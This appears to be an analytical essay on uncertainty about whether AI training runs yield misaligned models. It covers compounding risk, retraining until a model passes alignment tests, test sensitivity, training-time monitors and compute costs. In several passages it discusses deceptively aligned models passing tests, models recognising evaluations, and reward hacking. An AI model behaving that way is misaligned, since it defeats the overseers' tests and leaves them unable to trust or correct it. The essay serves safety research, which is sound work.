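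*Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) instead treats aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure and epistemic uncertainty as one of the observer. In its example, a structure's strength averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the load on it averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4. If both follow bell curves, the structure's probability of failure is about 0.27%. If engineers aren't sure of the averages and standard deviations, that probability becomes uncertain too.

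The failure probability of a recipe, θ, works the same way, and the two views can be combined. Once the modeller has decided what counts as the recipe, θ is a property of that recipe, but the decision affects which uncertainties remain.

Machine learning researchers have criticised the two-way split itself. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, an article from ICLR Blogposts, describes a learner that has narrowed the probability of an outcome to either 0 or 1. Some researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining possibilities disagree, which makes it as large as possible here. Others measure it by how many possibilities remain, which makes it close to zero. The article also cites experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues with twelve methods that estimate both kinds of uncertainty. Each method's two estimates had a rank correlation of 0.8 to 0.999,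 so they seem to have measured much the same thing in practice.

Bickford Smith and colleagues think two terms are too few to cover all the quantities researchers care about. Someone who watches enough tosses of a fair coin will be almost certain of its bias, even though the tosses are as random as ever. Similarly, we could be almost certain of a recipe's θ and still not know how its next run will turn out. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest asking how far a model's uncertainty would fall if it received unlimited data. The answer depends on the class of models, since a better class might predict outcomes that a worse one could not predict even with unlimited data.

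Much of this criticism concerns a model's uncertainty about its own predictions, which is hard to split because nobody can observe the two parts separately. The split is clearer for training runs because researchers can estimate θ by counting failures, though they still have to say what they varied between runs.

### Before and after the run

Lewis held that the chance of a past event is always 0 or 1. Hoefer disagrees and gives the example of a coin he tossed the day before. It landed tails, but he thinks the chance of heads was one half and still is, though he now has better information. Someone who hasn't heard the result can still reasonably bet on it at even odds.

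The same is true of a trained model that nobody has tested. If θ is known to be 10%, then 10% is still a reasonable probability that the model is misaligned. But there is now a particular model to examine. Suppose a test flags 80% of misaligned models and 5% of aligned ones.

- If the model passes, the probability that it is misaligned falls to (0.1 × 0.2)/(0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95), or about 2.3%.
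- If the test flags it, the probability rises to (0.1 × 0.8)/(0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 64%.

The recipe's θ stays at 10%. This model's outcome is already fixed, and the test gives the developer partial information about it. By the engineers' definition, the uncertainty about this model has changed from aleatory to epistemic, because the developer can now reduce it.

The change can begin before training ends, since developers can test saved copies along the way.

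### Three meanings of "genuinely aleatory"

Asking whether the outcome of a training run is aleatory can mean asking whether it is physically random, whether anyone could predict it in practice, or whether the same recipe could produce a different outcome. These questions can have different answers. A recipe that always produces a misaligned model may still surprise the first developer who tries it. Physically random hardware noise could make every run slightly different, even if every run produced an aligned model.

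A developer can look for physical randomness by repeating a run with the same seed and comparing the weights. If the weights differ, something other than the seed affected the result, most likely the order in which the hardware added numbers. Whether that order is ultimately random is a question for physicists, and Loewer points out that some versions of quantum theory are deterministic.

A developer could also draw the seed from a quantum device. If quantum events are truly random, even someone who accepts Schaffer's arguments could agree that, before the draw, the chance of getting a misaligned model is θ. Strevens calls this a derived probability because it comes from the chances of the starting conditions. But the draw would still select from the same four billion or so models, so using a quantum device has little bearing on safety.

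Researchers could test whether the outcome is unpredictable in practice by training many small models and trying to predict from the seeds, the starting weights or early saved copies which ones will be misaligned. If no method predicts new runs better than a forecaster who always answers θ, the outcome is unpredictable with the methods available. The result may depend on the stage of training, since the method that van der Wal and colleagues used to identify two bad pretraining runs became reliable only late.

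To find out whether the recipe leaves the outcome open, researchers need to compare runs with different seeds. One aligned and one misaligned model from the same recipe would show that it does, if the tests were good enough to tell them apart. The hundred BERTs provide this kind of evidence for grammatical rules. The evidence for misalignment is weaker, because many of the differences between seeds could be noise or are differences of degree. Agreement between a few runs can't prove that a recipe leaves nothing open. Whether a developer was lucky depends on whether the recipe left the outcome open, even if the developer can reproduce the model exactly from its seed.

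## What follows for estimates of catastrophe and for retraining?

If an AI system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given month, the risk grows over time only if each later month adds new risk. If every month carried an independent 5% chance, the probability of a catastrophe within five years would be about 95% (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). One AI researcher made this argument but later withdrew it, because the 5% might express ignorance rather than chance. For example, there might be a 95% probability that the system is completely safe and a 5% probability that it causes a catastrophe on its first day. Running it for five years would then be no riskier than running it for a day.

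### Which risks add up

Other researchers replied that the distinction between chance and ignorance doesn't fully resolve the question. A risk compounds this way only if the months are independent, meaning that getting through one month doesn't change the chance of getting through the next.

The risk from a chance event compounds only if the event is repeated. Suppose 5% of training runs that use a given recipe produce a misaligned model, which does its damage as soon as someone switches it on. A developer who trains and releases one model takes a 5% risk, but running that model for another month, or running more copies of it, doesn't increase that risk.

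The risk from not knowing where a model fails, on the other hand, can compound over many questions. Suppose a well-meaning model fails badly on 1% of all possible questions, and nobody knows which ones. The model may answer each question the same way every time, so chance plays no part. But a user who can't recognise the dangerous questions still faces a 1% risk with each new question. The probability of at least one bad failure in 100 questions is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

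A 5% risk in the first month is therefore compatible with very different risks over five years.

| How the risk works | Risk over five years |
|---|---|
| 5% every month, independently | 95% |
| Either zero or 10% every month, equally likely | 50% |
| 5% in the first month, then 0.1% a month | 10% |
| 5% in the first month, then nothing | 5% |

People who run large computer systems often find that the risk of failure is high at first and low later, because new hardware and software tend to fail soon after they start running.

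Since monthly rates are easy to misuse, it may be better to directly estimate the probability that a system ever becomes dangerous. But a monthly rate is useful to someone who plans to run a system only briefly, or who expects to be better prepared for its failures later. Some risks may also recur every month, because an advanced system could start out harmless and become dangerous during use, for instance by escaping from a restricted environment or working out something new about the world.

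Each training run is a new chance to produce a misaligned model, so this risk can add up across models even if it doesn't add up over the months that one model is in use.

### Five training runs

Suppose developers train five models with the same recipe and release them all, and a forecaster gives each run a 10% chance of producing a misaligned model. The probability that at least one is misaligned depends on which of the three earlier beliefs about the failure probability θ the forecaster holds.

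- If θ is certainly 0.1, it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.
- If θ is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, it is ½ × (1 − 0.8⁵), or 34%.
- If the recipe either always fails (10%) or never fails (90%), it is 10%.

The expected number of misaligned models is 0.5 in all three cases, so not knowing θ doesn't make the situation safer. This uncertainty, the epistemic part of the variance, only makes failures more likely to occur together.

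| Belief about θ | At least one of five misaligned | At least three | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0.1 | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 0 or 0.2, equally likely | 34% | 2.9% | 0.02% |
| 10% chance of 1, otherwise 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Whether it is more worrying for models to fail independently or together depends on what it would take to cause a catastrophe. If a single misaligned model is enough, independent failures are more dangerous. But if people could use aligned models to detect and contain a misaligned one, all the models failing together would be much worse. Models from different developers may also fail together, because their developers use similar data, methods and published ideas.

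A forecast such as "a 10% chance of misalignment" gives little information about the risk from many models. A more useful forecast would also include the probability that a second model is misaligned if the first one is.

### What a clean run teaches

Suppose we know for certain that the first of the five models is aligned. Someone who was already sure that θ = 0.1 learns nothing about the recipe from this. If someone instead thought θ was equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, the model was certain to be aligned if θ = 0 and 80% likely to be aligned if θ = 0.2. Their probability that θ = 0.2 falls from 50% to 0.4/0.9, or about 44%.

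| Belief before the first run | Chance that the next run fails | Chance of at least one failure in the next four |
|---|---|---|
| θ certainly 0.1 | 10% | 34% |
| θ = 0 or 0.2, equally likely | 8.9% | 26% |
| θ = 1 with probability 10%, otherwise 0 | 0% | 0% |

People who attribute most of the risk to ignorance should therefore lower their estimates quickly after a good result, while people who attribute it to chance should hardly change theirs.

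Nobody knows for certain that a model is aligned. Suppose a test catches 70% of misaligned models and wrongly rejects 10% of aligned ones. For someone who thinks the training recipe either always fails or never fails, and starts with a 10% probability that it always fails, a pass lowers that probability to 3.6%. A long record of good behaviour can be even weaker evidence, since a deceptively aligned model could have the same record.

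Evidence from one model can also change the estimate for another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", even though Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 on an automated audit of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic attributes the higher rating to its greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. This would make little sense if each model's alignment were an independent random outcome with known odds.

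### Training again until a model passes

If chance plays a large part in alignment, developers could train several models and keep a good one. This can work only if θ is below 1 and a test can tell good models from bad ones.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an online essay, gives the example of a developer with a list of training ideas. A model trained with a random idea from the list has a 10% chance of being aligned. The developer has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The developer tests each model, discards it if it fails, and tries another random idea. Out of every 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones would pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

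The essay contrasts this with rewarding the model during training for passing the test. If a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass, training will probably make that change and leave the model misaligned, so the chance of alignment would stay at about 10%. Similarly, someone who wants to give money to a French speaker can test strangers fairly well by asking them to translate one sentence, but if a poster announces the sentence in advance, anyone can look up the answer.

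With a more reliable recipe, where θ = 0.2, 20 out of 100 runs produce misaligned models. The test that catches 70% of misaligned models and rejects 10% of aligned ones passes 6 of these 20, along with 72 of the 80 aligned models. So 6 of the 78 passing models are misaligned, or 7.7%. If misaligned models pass the test as often as aligned ones, the share stays at 20% however many models the developer discards.

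*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the essay, writes the calculation in terms of odds:

odds of alignment after a pass = P(pass if aligned) / P(pass if misaligned) × odds of alignment before the test

For the recipe with θ = 0.2, the odds before the test are 4 to 1. The test multiplies them by 0.9/0.3 = 3, which gives 12 to 1.

The reply uses the formula to argue that developers need not always keep a good test out of training. Training on the test makes it less informative but may make alignment more likely, especially early in training, when the model's values are still easy to change and it can't yet cheat. If training on the test raised the share of aligned runs from 80% to 95%, the odds of alignment would be 19 to 1 even if the test had become useless, which is better than 12 to 1. But the developer would then need another way to find out whether the share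 was 95%.

### How much a failed attempt should count

These calculations assume that a failed attempt doesn't affect the forecast for the next one. A commenter on the original essay objected that the attempts are probably correlated, since alignment may be easy enough that many ideas work or so hard that practically none do. The essay's defenders answered that testing would still help in the easy case, because some ideas would probably fail even then. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* adds that every failed test should lower a developer's confidence in the recipe and in their other ideas.

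This can change the result completely. Take a recipe that either always fails (10%) or never fails (90%), and assume that the test's errors are independent from one run to the next. The probability that a passing model is misaligned depends on how many attempts came before it:

- 3.6% if the first model passes,
- 21% if one model fails and the next passes, and
- 64% if two models fail and the next passes.

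A developer who kept retraining until a model passed the test would end up with a misaligned model 10% of the time, the same as with no test. If the recipe always produces misaligned models, one of them will eventually pass.

If θ is known to be 0.2, however, a passing model has a 7.7% chance of being misaligned no matter how many earlier attempts failed. Retraining is therefore a good response when a model failed by chance, but it is dangerous when the training recipe is at fault, and developers often won't know which is the case. They could limit the number of attempts in advance and investigate each failure before trying again. A regulator who sees a passing result would also need to know how many models the developer had discarded.

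### Tests that miss the failure

The benefit of retraining depends heavily on the test's sensitivity, the share of misaligned models that it catches. *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97% pass rate means much less if the test's sensitivity is 60% than if it is 99%. For a recipe with θ = 0.2 and a test that rejects 10% of aligned models, 10% of the models that pass would be misaligned at 60% sensitivity, compared with 0.3% at 99%.

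*Calibrating alignment evals* proposes measuring a test's sensitivity by fine-tuning models to have known faults, then checking how many the test detects. Researchers could, for example, train models to flatter users in 5% to 50% of their answers and find the lowest rate the test detects. This would be expensive for the largest models, and a capable model might recognise the procedure. Planted faults may also be easier to detect than those that arise by accident in training.

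A test could miss a failure because the model recognises the test. Anthropic reports that the internal activity of its model Claude Sonnet 5 appears largely to distinguish tests from real use. So far this has had only modest effects on the model's behaviour. If a future model behaved well only when it detected a test, it would pass, and discarding the models that failed would not remove it.

Selection can even increase the share of misaligned models. Suppose a test penalises models for admitting mistakes. Aligned models admit theirs and pass 80% of the time, while misaligned models hide theirs and always pass. With θ = 0.2, the misaligned share rises from 20% before the test to 24% among the models that pass.

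Using several tests helps if they fail for different reasons. Two independent tests, each with a sensitivity of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10%, would reduce the share of misaligned models from 20% to 2.7% among those that pass both. But if both tests miss the same kind of misaligned model, the second adds little.

### Picking the best score

So far, models have been treated as either passing or failing. A developer who scores each model can also train several and keep the one with the best score, but some of that score will be due to luck on the test.

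Suppose ten models all misbehave in exactly 5% of answers, and a developer tests each on 500 questions and picks the one with the lowest rate. Sampling noise has a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, so the lowest measured rate will typically be about 3.5%. On new questions, the chosen model would misbehave about 5% of the time. If the models really differ, the lowest measured rate is still too optimistic, but the chosen model will probably be better than average.

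Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, tested whether "lucky" seeds keep their advantage. They trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits and ten to spot frost in pictures of Mars, changing only the seed within each group. For each network, they used software to try to prove, for each of 100 pictures, that no change to the picture below a given size could alter the network's answer. They call the share of pictures for which this proof succeeded the certified robustness.

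The digit networks were all about 99.5% accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.06 points. But at one size of input change, their certified robustness averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Networks with similar accuracy therefore differed greatly in safety, at least in this narrow sense.

Le and Cao then split the 100 pictures into two halves and compared the scores. For the digit networks, the correlation between the halves was 0.97 to 0.99, depending on the size of change, so a network that did well on one half nearly always did well on the other. For the frost networks, the correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.83, so a high score on one half was a much less reliable sign of a good network.

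Test noise can explain much of the contrast. With 100 pictures, a score near 60% has a sampling error of about 5 points. The standard deviation between digit networks was 20 to 29 points, which is far too large to be noise. Between frost networks it was mostly 5 or 6 points, so many of the apparently lucky seeds may have scored well only because they happened to suit the pictures tested. Ten networks also give only a rough estimate of a correlation. The lowest, 0.31, is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8.

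Le and Cao consider it unsound to pick the best seed after verification, because this treats the seed as a setting to tune and because a large gain from a new seed gives little reason to think the network has learned the structure of the problem. This is a good objection to claims about a training method, but it is weaker for a developer who will release one particular model, because the digit networks with high scores were more robust on both sets of pictures. The frost results still show why the developer should confirm the choice with a second test.

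That second test needs new questions. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) show why with an extreme example, a lending rule that approves exactly the applicants who repaid their loans in one dataset and every applicant in another. The rule is perfectly accurate on the first dataset and treats all groups equally on the second, but it is useless for new applicants. In the paper's experiments, choosing among many randomly generated models sometimes did reduce the gap between groups on new data, in some cases without loss of performance.

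### How many models to train

Companies can afford to retrain lending and hiring models thousands of times in search of a better one. Under American discrimination law, a company may be liable if it refuses a less discriminatory method that serves its business equally well. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, ask when a company can reasonably stop retraining.

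Let c be the cost of training one more model and b the value of reducing the gap between groups by one unit. The company should continue as long as

b × expected reduction from one more model > c

The company doesn't know the expected reduction, because it doesn't know what models further runs would produce. Hays and colleagues derive an upper limit on this reduction that the company can recalculate after every run and that holds with high probability no matter when the company stops training.

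The returns from retraining diminish quickly. If all runs come from the same recipe and no two models tie, the tenth model has a one in ten chance of being the best so far, and the hundredth a one in a hundred chance. In experiments with credit, employment and housing data, the gap between groups often varied by about 20 percentage points between models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by hundredths of a percent on average, and in several cases the gains were tiny after fewer than ten.

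Each model in those experiments cost about $0.00004 to train. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* gives the hypothetical example of frontier runs that cost $10 billion each, of which a company might be willing to discard several. The average number of runs needed to get one that passes is 1 divided by the probability of a pass. That probability is 78% for the recipe with θ = 0.2 and 18% for the list of ideas that work 10% of the time, so the developer needs about 1.3 runs in the first case and 5.6 in the second. In the second case, a company that could afford only three runs would have a 55% chance that all three fail, and would then be under pressure to release one anyway.

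### Which stage to repeat

Repeating only post-training is cheaper, but it may not change the behaviour that went wrong. Chang and colleagues compared 150 models with a billion weights each by how often they complied with each of about 3,200 harmful requests. Models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in their post-training seed had nearly the same weak spots, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the pretraining seed also differed, and to 0.779 when the pretraining data differed too.

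If a developer finds a specific weakness, repeating post-training with a new seed probably won't fix it. Even a new pretraining run may not help much. Chang and colleagues took the tenth of requests on which one model failed most often and gave them to models from other pretraining runs with the same data. Those models failed only about 7% less often.

The results of a safety check on one model only partly apply to its replacement. Of 91 types of attack, the one that worked best on one model still worked best in 67% of comparisons when the post-training seed changed, but in only 27% when the pretraining seed changed. A developer who retrains from the beginning therefore has to repeat the search for weaknesses. These results concern refusals in small models. Fine-tuning can introduce other kinds of misbehaviour, and a new fine-tuning seed may have more effect on those.

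### Checks before the end of training

Retraining takes less compute if the developer can spot a bad run early. In the example that needs 5.6 runs on average, a test one fifth of the way through training would cut the total compute to that of about 1.9 full runs, if it worked as well as a test at the end. It might work better, because a weaker model is less able to deceive the testers. But a model that looks good at that point could still change later.

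In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that checks a model's internal activity every ten training steps. Before fine-tuning, they identify seven directions in this activity that correspond to traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. During training, they give the model 115 neutral prompts and measure how far its average activity has moved along each direction. A statistical model fitted to earlier runs then estimates the misalignment rate from these shifts, and the monitor raises an alarm if the estimate is above 6%.

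The test covered 36 runs across four models, three datasets and three seeds. The monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous saved copies and raised a false alarm on 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came no later than the change in behaviour.

Nearly half of the copies in the test were dangerous. If only 1% were, about two thirds of the alarms would be false with the same error rates. Nghiem and colleagues sensibly propose using an alarm as a reason to run more expensive tests, and they warn that the monitor may need refitting for a new model or training method. Their experiments used deliberately harmful data, so they don't show whether the monitor would detect a rare bad run of an ordinary training recipe.

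Developers don't always have to restart training when tests flag a problem. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that in some experiments on emergent misalignment, they could have kept an earlier snapshot of the model that was still safe. Changing the order of training problems can also delay reward hacking. Anthropic saves snapshots of its models during training, although most of the evaluations in its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are of the final snapshots.

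Some problems may be predictable before training starts. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tests whether language models can predict whether fine-tuning on a given dataset will significantly increase a particular kind of misbehaviour. One method also uses the results of training weaker models on the same data. Such a forecast can help a developer reject a bad recipe or remove harmful examples. But a forecast based only on the data is the same for every seed, so it can't identify the unlucky runs.

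### What extra runs would cost

Companies already spend much more on experiments than on the final training runs that produce their released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million, or roughly 10%, went to final training runs. The share was 12.3% for the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% for its competitor MiniMax, over slightly later periods.

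At those prices, training every released OpenAI model twice would have added about 10% to the company's research computing bill, and training each five times about 40%. For MiniMax, five runs per model would have added about 90%. These figures leave out the cost of delay and of testing each model thoroughly.

The 2024 share may also be out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If final runs now take a larger share, repeating them would use more of the budget.
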